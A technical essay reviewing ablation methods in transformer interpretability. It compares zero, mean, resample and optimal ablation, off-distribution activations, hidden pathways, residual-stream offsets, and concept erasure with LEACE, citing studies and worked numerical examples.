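| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, a better constant than zero would have avoided nearly nine-tenths of the loss from zeroing. Attention sinks at the first token don't explain this, because Li and Janson left that token's activations unchanged when they zeroed a component.

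The lost mean offset explains only about a third of the excess loss. On average, switching from zero to the mean lowers the loss by 0.018, and switching from the mean to the fitted constant lowers it by another 0.037.

The last row compares how the methods rank components, since researchers often run ablation studies to get this ranking. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because it changes little of the prompt, which makes conflicts with the other components less likely. Zero ablation's ranking agrees least with the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

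But counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth for importance. Its average loss is more than eight times that of optimal ablation, although the two are close for the median component, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap. These may well be the components that handle names, because the altered prompt would spoof them too by giving them other people's names.

### Circuits

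The choice of constant matters more when a researcher ablates most of the model at once. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is supposed to be enough for a task, and researchers usually test it by ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson represented GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 connections, or edges, each carrying one component's output to a later component. They searched for the circuits with the lowest loss at each size under four types of ablation, which did not include zero ablation.

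For name-picking circuits of 1,000 edges, about 3% of the graph, the best loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The difference was larger for smaller circuits. Optimal ablation also gave the lowest loss on a second task, in which the model completes a phrase such as "The strike lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year.

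On the name-picking task, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 29% below that of the same-sized circuit researchers had worked out by hand. Under the other three methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the manual one and 84% to 85% lower loss. On the year task, the reductions were 42% under optimal ablation and 70% to 84% under the other methods. Li and Janson conclude that the manual circuits contain roughly the right parts, and that they looked bad under the older methods because the ablated components were sending misleading values into them. It is also possible that the fitted constants supply something the manual circuits lack.

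Researchers may also use zero ablation without recognizing it. To see what a model would predict at an intermediate layer, they often apply the unembedding directly to the residual stream there, which Li and Janson point out is equivalent to zeroing every later layer. They instead replaced the outputs of the later attention layers with fitted constants and let the MLP blocks run. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the resulting predictions were within 0.01 of the final ones from about layer 35 onward. The tuned lens, a trained linear map that serves the same purpose, did not get that close even at the last layer.

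### Is all of the excess spoofing?

Li and Janson attribute the excess loss "entirely" to spoofing. That is true if spoofing means any harm that a better constant would have avoided, but that definition covers more than inserting a false signal.

Suppose component A outputs 4 or 6, another component outputs b = −1 or 1, and a later neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 4), where a is A's output. With A fixed at 5, the neuron outputs 0 or 2 depending on b. With A fixed at 0, it always outputs 0. Zeroing A therefore deletes the information about b from the neuron's output, even though A never carried that information. This damage is avoidable, so it counts towards the excess, but it is more like extra deletion than a false signal about the text. The rescaling of other components through normalization is similar.

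The excess can also understate spoofing, because even the best constant may be misleading. If a neuron encodes three possible labels as 0, 5 and 10, no constant means "unknown". A value of 5 represents the middle label, and 2.5 is at best ambiguous between two of the three. Li and Janson acknowledge this limit for components that usually convey strong and exact information.

A fitted constant may also cause the opposite error by helping the model. Li and Janson score the ablated model against the intact one, so no constant can make it look better than the original. But when a researcher ablates hundreds of components and fits their constants together, the constants might make the remaining components do the task through a mechanism the intact model doesn't use. Li and Janson accept that this could happen, but they doubt that a model would have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task.

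Li and Janson tested whether the fitted constants could create the behaviour themselves by fitting constants for random circuits. For name-picking, random circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average loss of 2.72 under optimal ablation, against 0.18 for a circuit their search had found. Constants alone evidently can't make arbitrary parts of the model do the task, but they did help, since random circuits had a loss of 4.53 under mean ablation. To save time, Li and Janson fitted these constants for only 200 training steps instead of the usual 10,000, although a smaller check suggested that more steps would not have changed much. The test is good evidence against constants creating the behaviour from nothing, but weaker evidence about whether they could make up for a small shortfall in a nearly adequate circuit.

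The answer also depends on the set of inputs D. The table shows the ablation loss for the question-detecting neuron at different proportions of texts containing a question.

| Texts with a question | Zero | Mean | Optimal | Share of the zero ablation loss that is excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 23% |
| 50% | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 100% | 2.72 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, the best constant is about 1.17, which gives "Yes" its average probability over the texts, 14%. The constant contains no information about any particular text, but it contains the base rate in D because it was fitted to D. Zero is the only one of these replacements that doesn't depend on D.

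In the last row, the neuron outputs 6 on every text and the fitted constant is 6, so optimal ablation gives the neuron an importance of zero. But every prediction in that row depends on the 6. Whether zero is the right result depends on the purpose of the study. The neuron doesn't help the model distinguish between texts in D, but it matters a great deal for explaining why the model expects "Yes" at all.

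Resampling also distorts a model's output more when the prompts are less alike. The year prompts all follow one template, but the name prompts follow several, so a resampled activation in the name-picking task often comes from a different word in a different sentence. The best circuits Li and Janson found for the year task had a loss of 0.056 with resampling and 0.033 with mean ablation. For name-picking, the losses were 1.78 and 0.26.

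### Later uses and criticisms

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly use optimal ablation as one option among several, and its advantage is less clear in them. In the interpretability benchmark *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used optimal ablation to choose which edges to include in a circuit. They estimated each edge's importance from gradients and scored each circuit by how far its behaviour differed from the full model's, with 0 as a perfect score.

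| Model and task | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name-picking | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, name-picking | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do best because they also used it to score the finished circuits. They avoided this bias in another test, which used a small model trained to contain a known circuit. There, the method recovered the true edges about equally well with optimal ablation (0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) and mean ablation (0.78), and slightly less well with counterfactual ablation (0.73).

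This doesn't contradict Li and Janson's measurements, which concern the size of the loss and the ranking of whole components. Mueller and colleagues also fitted the constants before searching for a circuit to save computation, whereas Li and Janson fitted them during the search. Mueller and colleagues report that optimal ablation takes too long to run as models get larger, which may be one reason that Li and Subramani, who cite the method, did not use it.

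GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on about 0.9% of name-picking prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept the manual circuit of 26 heads, ablated the other heads, and checked whether the circuit still chose the same name as the full model.

| Ablation of the other heads | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
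| Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | about 100% | 10.0% |

Optimal ablation matches the model almost perfectly on its correct answers and worst on its mistakes, as one would expect from constants fitted to minimize average loss over prompts that the model nearly always gets right. Resampling has a higher figure on the mistakes, but some of those matches are accidental. With only two names to choose from, a circuit that errs on 9% of the prompts the model gets right will also reproduce some of the model's mistakes by chance.

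Zhang and colleagues then restored the outputs of some omitted heads at 63 head-position combinations and used mean ablation elsewhere. On a new set of prompts, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. The omitted heads therefore carried information that decided the model's answer on a few prompts. A low average loss under optimal ablation can hide such a contribution.

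The pattern doesn't hold on every task. When a four-layer model completed the documentation of Python functions, the manual circuit reproduced 42.5% of the model's mistakes under optimal ablation, 38.9% under resample ablation and 35.8% under mean ablation. The model was wrong on about 35% of the prompts, so its mistakes had far more influence on the fitted constants.

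## What it means for a zeroed activation to be off-distribution

Researchers often object that zero ablation takes a model off-distribution, meaning that later layers receive activations unlike those the model produces on ordinary inputs. This objection runs together three claims about the replacement:

1. It is a rare value. The unit seldom or never outputs this number, as when a neuron's output always lies between 4 and 6 and a researcher sets it to 0.
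2. It is a distant vector. Each of its numbers may be common, but the component never produces anything close to the whole vector.
3. It makes a new combination. The component does produce this vector, but never alongside the other activations present on this input.

If a number never occurs in an activation, no vector or combination containing it occurs either, but a vector or combination can be absent even when each of its numbers is common. Suppose a head writes (5, 0), (0, 5), (−5, 0) or (0, −5), depending on which season a text describes. If the seasons are equally common, each coordinate is 0 half of the time. But the head never writes (0, 0), which is a distance of 5 from each of its four outputs. The mean output is also (0, 0), so mean ablation has the same problem, even though zero ablation removes no mean offset here.

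A vector can be unusual even when each of its entries is a common value, and this effect grows with the number of dimensions. If the 64 numbers in a head's output were independent standard normal variables, zero would be the most likely value for each of them. But the length of the vector would nearly always be between 6 and 10, so the zero vector, which has length 0, would be unlike anything the head produces.

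Even if a component often outputs zero, setting it to zero can produce a combination of activations that never normally occurs. Suppose neuron u outputs 1 on English texts and 0 on French ones, neuron v does the opposite, and every text is in one of these languages. The pair (u, v) is then always (1, 0) or (0, 1), but zeroing u on an English text makes it (0, 0). A later neuron that computes ReLU(1 − u − v) outputs 0 on every ordinary text but 1 after this ablation.

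Nearly every ablation creates a combination of activations that the model practically never produces, because, as Li and Janson point out, a network's activations almost determine one another. For example, one can usually recover a neuron's value from the other neurons in its layer, so changing that value alone creates such a combination. They conclude that it often makes no sense to speak of an out-of-distribution problem for internal components, and they ask instead whether the replacement spoofs later layers.

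A researcher could in principle avoid new combinations by drawing the replacement only from values that fit the other activations. Studies of input features do this approximately, for example by filling in a pixel based on the pixels around it. But inside a network, this would usually return the original value. In the language example, v = 0 is only compatible with u = 1, so the "ablated" neuron would keep its value and lose no information. Deleting what a component encodes therefore nearly always requires a combination that never occurs naturally.

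### The causal scrubbing arguments

The best-known argument against zero and mean ablation comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a way to test explanations of a model's behaviour. Causal scrubbing takes an activation that the explanation treats as irrelevant and replaces it with its value on another input. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

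Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that when people say a component doesn't matter, they more plausibly mean that later layers may depend on its usual distribution of outputs, but not on which output goes with which input. If later layers ignored the output completely, replacing it with an enormous number would do no harm, but in real models this would destroy the behaviour. Resampling tests the more plausible claim directly because it keeps the distribution and breaks the link to the input. Zeroing instead tests whether the model would behave the same without the component.

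The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* gives three arguments against both zero and mean ablation. One is that they take the model off-distribution without a principled choice of value. Zero may be far from every output a component produces, and so may the mean, as in the example of the four seasons. This argument doesn't apply to every constant, because many neurons do output zero, and a component's most common output is by definition one it produces.

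Another argument is that a constant can shift measured performance in either direction. The appendix describes a model that predicts a number and gives larger answers when a component is fixed at its mean, even though the component is irrelevant on the inputs studied. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and the ablation adds 2 to every prediction. If the model would have predicted 12, its squared error rises from 4 to 16, and the component looks important. If it would have predicted 8, the error falls from 4 to 0, and the component looks harmful. Any constant outside the component's normal outputs could do this. Part of the problem comes from scoring the model against the correct answer. Li and Janson instead measure error against the intact model's own prediction, which would give a squared error of 4 in both cases. The component would still look more important than it is, but it could not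 look harmful.

The remaining argument is that constants remove variation that the model may depend on. The appendix describes a hypothetical model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned to fall back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 triggers the fallback, so performance barely changes and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 reduces performance much more because the model continues to use M2's output, which now comes from another input. This argument applies to any constant that triggers the fallback, including one fitted by optimal ablation. The two results are compatible because the model uses M2 when M2 is working but can perform almost as well without it.

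None of these arguments is specific to zero. They are stronger against zero than against the mean only where zero is farther from the component's usual outputs or affects later layers more.

### Resampling also makes new combinations

A resampled activation is typical of its component, but it comes from a different input than the activations around it. In the language example, suppose half of the texts are in English and half in French. Zeroing u produces the impossible pair (0, 0) on all the English texts, half of the total. Resampling u produces (0, 0) on half of the English texts and (1, 1) on half of the French ones, so it also produces an impossible pair on half of the total.

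Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. We can build a new vector by taking some entries from one activation vector that a model produces and the remaining entries from another. If every vector built this way is also one the model produces, then the set of vectors it produces must be a Cartesian product, meaning that every value of each entry occurs with every combination of values of the others. This follows because swapping in one entry at a time can build any combination of values, so a set that contains all the results must contain every combination.

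A disc of radius 1 is not a Cartesian product. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Activations in a transformer are also very unlikely to form a Cartesian product, because they all depend on the same text.

Redwood Research partly accepts this. It says in the appendix that the inputs to each computation should keep some of their usual correlations, though it isn't sure which ones matter. When several irrelevant activations feed into the same step, causal scrubbing therefore takes them all from a single other input.

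Breaking correlations can also make a model look better than it should. Suppose a model's output contains two error terms that are always equal, each with a variance of 1. Their sum has a variance of 4, but resampling them independently reduces it to 2, which lowers the model's squared error by 2. Redwood Research lists this among the ways an incomplete explanation can pass causal scrubbing.

### When resampling did more harm than zero

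Resampling can do more damage than zeroing, even though it uses typical values. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found this in most of their tests in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They ablated "attention neurons", the individual numbers in a head's result before the output matrix. They chose neurons at random, in steps of 10%, and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct.

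They compared zero and mean ablation with a method they call peak ablation, which sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and sets the neuron to the middle of the fullest bin, roughly its most common value. For resampling, they ran the language models on random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model, and the image model on random pixels. The table gives accuracy with half of the attention neurons ablated. RoBERTa fills in missing words, and ViT classifies images.

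| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Modal value | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled, random characters | 27.0% | 18.6% | – |
| Resampled, random tokens | 26.1% | 24.8% | – |
| Resampled, generated text | 17.9% | 16.1% | – |
| Resampled, random pixels | – | – | 39.3% |

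The three constants gave similar results because most attention neurons have roughly symmetric distributions centred on zero, so their mean and modal values are close to zero. A minority of neurons have two peaks or a peak away from zero, which may explain why the modal value did slightly better in the language models.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also found that zero and mean ablation gave similar results in Mistral. The study ablated units that respond to grammar and compared the drops in accuracy under the two methods. The correlation was at least 0.988 in Mistral and four other model families, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where mean activations often differ significantly from zero. The paper describes averaging over all units in all layers, so a mean near zero doesn't rule out offsets in individual units.

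Pochinkov and colleagues explain the damage from ablation as lost information plus noise. The further the replacement value is from the neuron's default, the more noise it adds. A resampled value is usually some distance from that default, in a direction unrelated to the current text.

Suppose a later layer uses the sum of many independent neurons, all with a mean of zero and the same variance. If a researcher zeroes half of them, the sum gets smaller but still has a correlation of 0.71 with its original value. If the researcher resamples them instead, the correlation is 0.50, because the resampled half adds unrelated variation. With 90% of the neurons replaced, the correlation is 0.32 for zeroing and 0.10 for resampling.

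The choice of source texts probably added to the damage. In ordinary resample ablation, the replacements come from the same set of inputs as the test. Here, the test text came from the Pile, a large collection of varied writing, while the replacements came from random strings or generated text. The network did produce those values, but some of them may be rare on ordinary text. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because generated text resembles ordinary writing more than random characters do, yet it did the most damage in Mistral and RoBERTa. Activations from coherent text may give later layers a more plausible false signal than activations from gibberish. The evidence for this is weak, because in OPT 1.3B, another language model, generated text did the least damage of the three sources at this level of ablation.

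Replacing activations with values from random tokens can give a lower loss than replacing them with a constant. With 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons ablated, values from random tokens gave a loss of 11.3, compared with 13.0 for zero and 13.5 for the modal value. At that level of ablation, the model was failing on most words under every method.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested more directly whether the size of a change accounts for its damage. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of layer. For each block, they took the change that mean ablation makes to the residual stream and shuffled its entries. The shuffled change has the same length and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, it lowered accuracy by almost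 exactly as much as the real ablation, with an average difference between −0.044 and 0.016 percentage points. However, ablating a single block did little damage to begin with, lowering accuracy by about 0.34 points on average.

In DeiT-Small, an image transformer with no Mamba layers, ablating a block did up to 4.2 points more damage than a shuffled change of the same size. In the MambaVision models, ablating all blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times the total damage of ablating them separately, far more than shuffled changes of the same size did. So the size of the change matters, but it is unlikely to explain all the damage when a researcher replaces half of a model's attention neurons.

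A smaller drop in performance also does not prove that zero is the better replacement. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components that its method had linked to a prediction (the circuit) and replaced all the others. The model still made the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The paper attributes zero's advantage to something unrelated to the circuit, so it considers the zero result the least informative of the three.

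### When an unusual activation matters

An unusual activation affects a model's behaviour only if later layers respond to it. Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural activations harmless, for many purposes, if it lies in the behavioural null-space of the later computation. Writing ψ for that computation, this is the set of changes v for which

ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every natural activation h

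Zeroing a component with output A(x) adds −A(x) to the next layer's input. If that layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and WA(x) is zero, its output stays the same, however unusual the input has become.

Suppose later layers use only the sign of an activation, and the activation is always at least 2 in magnitude. Changing it from 5 to 1 gives a value that never normally occurs, but the output stays the same because the sign does. Zero would be a poor replacement value because it has no sign, so the result would depend on how the later layers happen to handle zero.

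Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They illustrate this with a small circuit that takes in four numbers and computes

s = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The answer is class A if s is positive and class B otherwise. The circuit receives only the four inputs in the table, and the last ReLU outputs 0 on all of them. The right-hand columns show the results of zeroing h₃, which is otherwise always 1.

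| Input (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | Class | Intact score | Score with h₃ = 0 | Last ReLU with h₃ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

h₃ holds the last ReLU at zero. Without it, most of the score for class A comes from a unit that the intact circuit never uses. Every answer is still correct, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that h₃ does nothing.

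Grant and colleagues test this circuit with a different intervention, adding the difference between the two classes' average inputs to an input from class B to see whether this difference encodes the class. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the score rises to 0.5 and the answer changes to A, as the hypothesis predicts. But the whole score comes from the last ReLU, so the experiment gives the expected answer through a mechanism that the circuit doesn't use on natural inputs.

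A hidden pathway can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues add a third class and a further input to the circuit, the same intervention still gives A as long as the further input is below 0.75. Above that, it gives the third class, which normally requires the further input to exceed 1. They therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts. They also suggest checking which ReLU units an intervention switches on, which would have revealed the problem in this circuit.

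Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. An engineer who zeroes a head before deleting it wants to know how the model behaves with a zero there, so the measurement should include the effects of any hidden pathway that the zero activates. Those same effects would mislead a researcher who wants to know what the head does in the intact model.

Measuring how unusual an activation is doesn't reliably identify misleading interventions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. Among interventions that produced the expected answer, they tested whether the altered activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbours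 identified the ones that had worked through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", this measure scored between 0.21 and 0.44 (chance is 0.5) for pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. The misleading interventions therefore tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than the genuine interventions did.

Liu and Chen had more success by examining later layers. They forced every neuron in those layers back into its natural range and measured how much the model's preference for its answer fell. If the drop exceeded the model's typical preference on natural prompts, they flagged the intervention. This caught 80% to 94% of the misleading successes when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. In another version, they spread the pathway over 128 neurons and kept each within its range, so only the combination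 was unnatural. The check then caught at most 2.6%, so checking for rare values is a poor way to detect harmful combinations.

In the unmodified models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that was not allowed to use the most obvious direction for changing the answer. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The low rate for standard interventions is reassuring, but the check may miss unnatural combinations of activations, and Liu and Chen did not test zero ablation. Their full replacements used activations from a prompt that differed from the original in only one respect, such as whether the subject was singular or plural. Zeroing a component with a large mean offset can be a much bigger change.

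## Removing a direction from the residual stream

Some of the information a model represents has no dedicated component. For example, whether a noun is singular or plural may correspond to a direction in the residual stream to which many heads and neurons contribute. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that replacing whole neurons can't isolate a quantity that shares those neurons with other quantities. A researcher first has to change coordinates so that the quantity becomes a single number, and then intervene on that number.

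For a direction given by a unit vector v, the number is the dot product v·h. Directional ablation sets it to zero:

h′ = h − v(v·h)

Because v has length one, v·h′ = 0, and the part of h perpendicular to v is unchanged. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the standard version, which applies this edit at every token position and in every layer because later components could otherwise write along v again.

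The mean-preserving version sets the coordinate to its average, v·μ, where μ is now the mean of the whole residual stream at that layer:

h″ = h − v(v·(h − μ))

The two results differ by h″ − h′ = v(v·μ), which is the same vector on every input, so both edits remove all variation along v. They are equivalent to zero-ablating and mean-ablating, respectively, an imaginary neuron whose activation is v·h.

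Suppose the coordinate for grammatical number, v·h, is 7 after a singular noun and 9 after a plural one, and that singular and plural nouns are equally common. The coordinate then has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the model chooses between "is" and "are", and that the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 2(v·h − 8).

| | Coordinate | Distance moved, in standard deviations | Probability of "are" |
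|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, singular noun | 7 | – | 12% |
| Intact, plural noun | 9 | – | 88% |
| Mean-preserving ablation | 8 | 1 | 50% |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 7 or 9 | 0.00001% |

The average loss on this choice is 0.13 nats in the intact model, 0.69 after the mean-preserving edit and 8 after zeroing. Zeroing does worse because it puts every noun on the singular side of the midpoint, eight times as far from it as a real singular noun.

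Zeroing the component along a direction also lowers the normalization scale, as zeroing a head's output usually does. If it reduces the stream's length from 10 to 6, then under RMSNorm the rest of the stream enters the next layer 67% larger than it would have without the ablation.

### How far the residual stream is from the origin

An offset of eight standard deviations is plausible in some models and not in others. The usual evidence is the average cosine of the angle between activations from different texts. Write each activation as μ + δ. The deviations of two unrelated texts are independent, so the average dot product of their activations is |μ|². If all activations have about the same length, the average cosine is

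c ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + E|δ|²)

The quantity c is the share of the activations' squared length that comes from their mean, μ. It is 0 when the activations are centred on the origin and close to 1 when the mean is much larger than the deviations from it, δ. Along a randomly chosen direction, the mean is typically √(c/(1 − c)) standard deviations from zero, because the squared lengths of μ and δ are spread over the same d dimensions.

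In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured this cosine in 21 models and found values from 0.86 to 0.99 in the layers they examined most closely. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found much lower values for Llama and Mistral. The last column below applies the formula to these figures.

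| Model | Average cosine | Typical offset along a random direction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Mistral | about 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Pythia | about 0.8 | 2 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 2.5 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 10 |

So the grammatical-number example would be unremarkable in Qwen3-8B and extreme in Llama. Consistent with this picture of Llama, an older paper, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023), found a strong offset in GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but a much weaker one in Llama 2. At the opposite extreme from Llama, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports anisotropy, the tendency of activations to point the same way, of 0.997 for the base version of Gemma 3 1B and 0.982 for the instruction-tuned version.

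*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) notes that some researchers dispute the use of cosine similarity to measure how evenly activations vary across dimensions. That objection matters little here because the question is where the activations are centred.

A more serious problem is that many studies first average the activations over all the tokens of a text. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, did this for samples of code, then divided the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors. The ratio was 0.85 to 0.99 across the layers of CodeLlama and 0.92 to 0.97 in Qwen2.5-Coder. But CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, where massive activations give the first token's vector a length of about 3,000. In a 100-token text, that token adds a constant vector of length 30 to the average, while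 an ordinary token's vector is only about 20 long. The true offset at ordinary tokens could therefore be much smaller than these ratios suggest.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* by treating each token separately. They examined the activations of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as they trained it. The mean grew relative to the activations, most clearly in the early and middle layers, so the model acquires the offset during training. In the input to a late MLP block, nearly every token's activation had a positive cosine with the mean vector. In deep layers, the mean contributed almost nothing to the largest 0.1% of entries early in training, but later it typically accounted for about 95% of their squared size.

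### Dominant directions

Researchers have known since at least 2019 that a few directions dominate a transformer's activations. According to Holmström and colleagues, Biś and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of this comes from a shift common to all the vectors, and that subtracting the mean makes the activations look more evenly spread. Measurements by Cao and colleagues fit this account, since the strongest single direction in their activations had a cosine of about 0.99 with the mean vector.

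A researcher who ranks directions by size without centring the data would therefore rank the constant first and could mistake it for information about the text, as with massive activations.

A few directions can still dominate the residual stream after the mean is subtracted. In some middle layers of Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, two directions account for 98% of the variance around the mean. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of ten languages a token came from. In those layers, the classifiers did no better than chance using only the dominant directions, but were 96% to 99% accurate using only the remaining ones. Neither the mean nor the variance along a direction reliably indicates what information about the text it provides to later layers.

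ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, offers a guess about what the offset is for. Normalization treats a weak feature and a strong one alike if nothing else is in the stream, because it rescales both to the same length. A large constant gives the feature something to be measured against. Take the states (10, 0.5) and (10, 5), where the first number is the constant and the second is the strength of a feature. After RMSNorm, the feature is 0.07 in one and 0.63 in the other. If a researcher zeroes the first coordinate, both become 1.41, and the difference in strength is gone. The mean-preserving edit would leave both states untouched, since the first coordinate never varies. If the guess is right, zeroing along the mean can delete information that lies in other directions.

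### Mean-centring of steering vectors

Work on steering provides more direct evidence that the origin is a poor reference point. Researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream to push the output towards some property, such as a fantasy style. An obvious way to build one is to average the activations over many fantasy stories. Jorgensen and colleagues argue that this average is roughly αf + b, where f is the direction for fantasy, α is its strength and b is an offset common to all text. Mean-centring removes b by subtracting the average activation over ordinary training text.

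They tested the idea on GPT-2 XL by multiplying such averages by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens scored highest. Without centring, the averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all had the same top five tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the lists began with words like "enchanted" for fantasy, "humankind" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

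The offset affected behaviour too. In GPT-J, Jorgensen and colleagues added vectors meant to make the model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation. Centring didn't help in every layer, and the size of a layer's offset didn't predict how much centring helped there.

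Ablation studies sometimes handle the common offset inconsistently. They usually find a concept's direction v by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of another, which cancels the offset. But the standard formula for removing v projects relative to the origin, so the offset affects the edit. Projecting relative to the mean activation μ gives the same result only if v is orthogonal to μ, which this method doesn't guarantee.

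### Least-squares concept erasure

Directional ablation is meant to make a concept unavailable to later layers. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves when an edit does this for linear classifiers, which score an activation x by Wx plus a constant. No linear classifier can beat the best one that ignores x, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

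For the first half of the proof, suppose all classes have the same mean activation. With a convex loss, a classifier's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean. The classifier therefore does no better than a constant answer, namely the one it gives at the shared mean. For the second half, suppose two class means differ. Then giving the best constant classifier a small weight along the difference lowers its cross-entropy loss, so no constant answer is optimal.

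Now consider an affine edit, r(x) = Px + q, with a matrix P and a constant vector q. If the class means are m₁ and m₂, the edit changes their difference to

(Pm₁ + q) − (Pm₂ + q) = P(m₁ − m₂)

The constant q cancels, so it has no bearing on whether the concept is erased. It does affect how much the edit changes the activations. The average squared change is

E|r(X) − X|² = E|(P − I)(X − μ)|² + |Pμ + q − μ|²

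where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The last term is zero when q = μ − Pμ, and any other choice makes the edit larger than it has to be. This is why the smallest edit is affine and leaves the mean activation where it was. For directional ablation q is zero, and the last term equals (v·μ)². In the grammatical-number example, the average squared change is 65 for zeroing and 1 for the mean-preserving edit.

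The smallest edit also has to use correlations between directions. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label z. Both x₁ and z are −1 or 1 at random, and x₂ = x₁ + z. Adding an offset of 8 to x₂ shows both effects at once:

| Edit | New value of x₂ | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Projection through the origin | 0 | 66 |
| Mean-preserving projection | 8 | 2 |
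| LEACE | 8 + x₁ | 1 |

All three edits erase z completely. LEACE changes the activation least because it keeps the part of x₂ that x₁ can predict. In general, it subtracts the mean, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, reverses the rescaling, and adds the mean back. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a concept with two classes, LEACE removes at most one direction in the rescaled coordinates.

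The same example shows that removing a good classifier's direction can fail to erase the concept. Since x₂ − x₁ − 8 equals z, a perfect classifier would weight the two numbers by −1 and 1. But projecting out the direction (−1, 1) leaves both numbers equal to x₁ + 4 + z/2, and the class means still differ. An orthogonal projection of one direction erases a two-class concept only if the direction is parallel to the difference between the class means.

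Despite this guarantee, nonlinear layers may still recover a concept from features other than the mean. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can also still rank one group above another when their means are equal. For example, if a coordinate is −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3 in one group, and always 0 in the other, both means are 0, but the second group scores higher two-thirds of the time.

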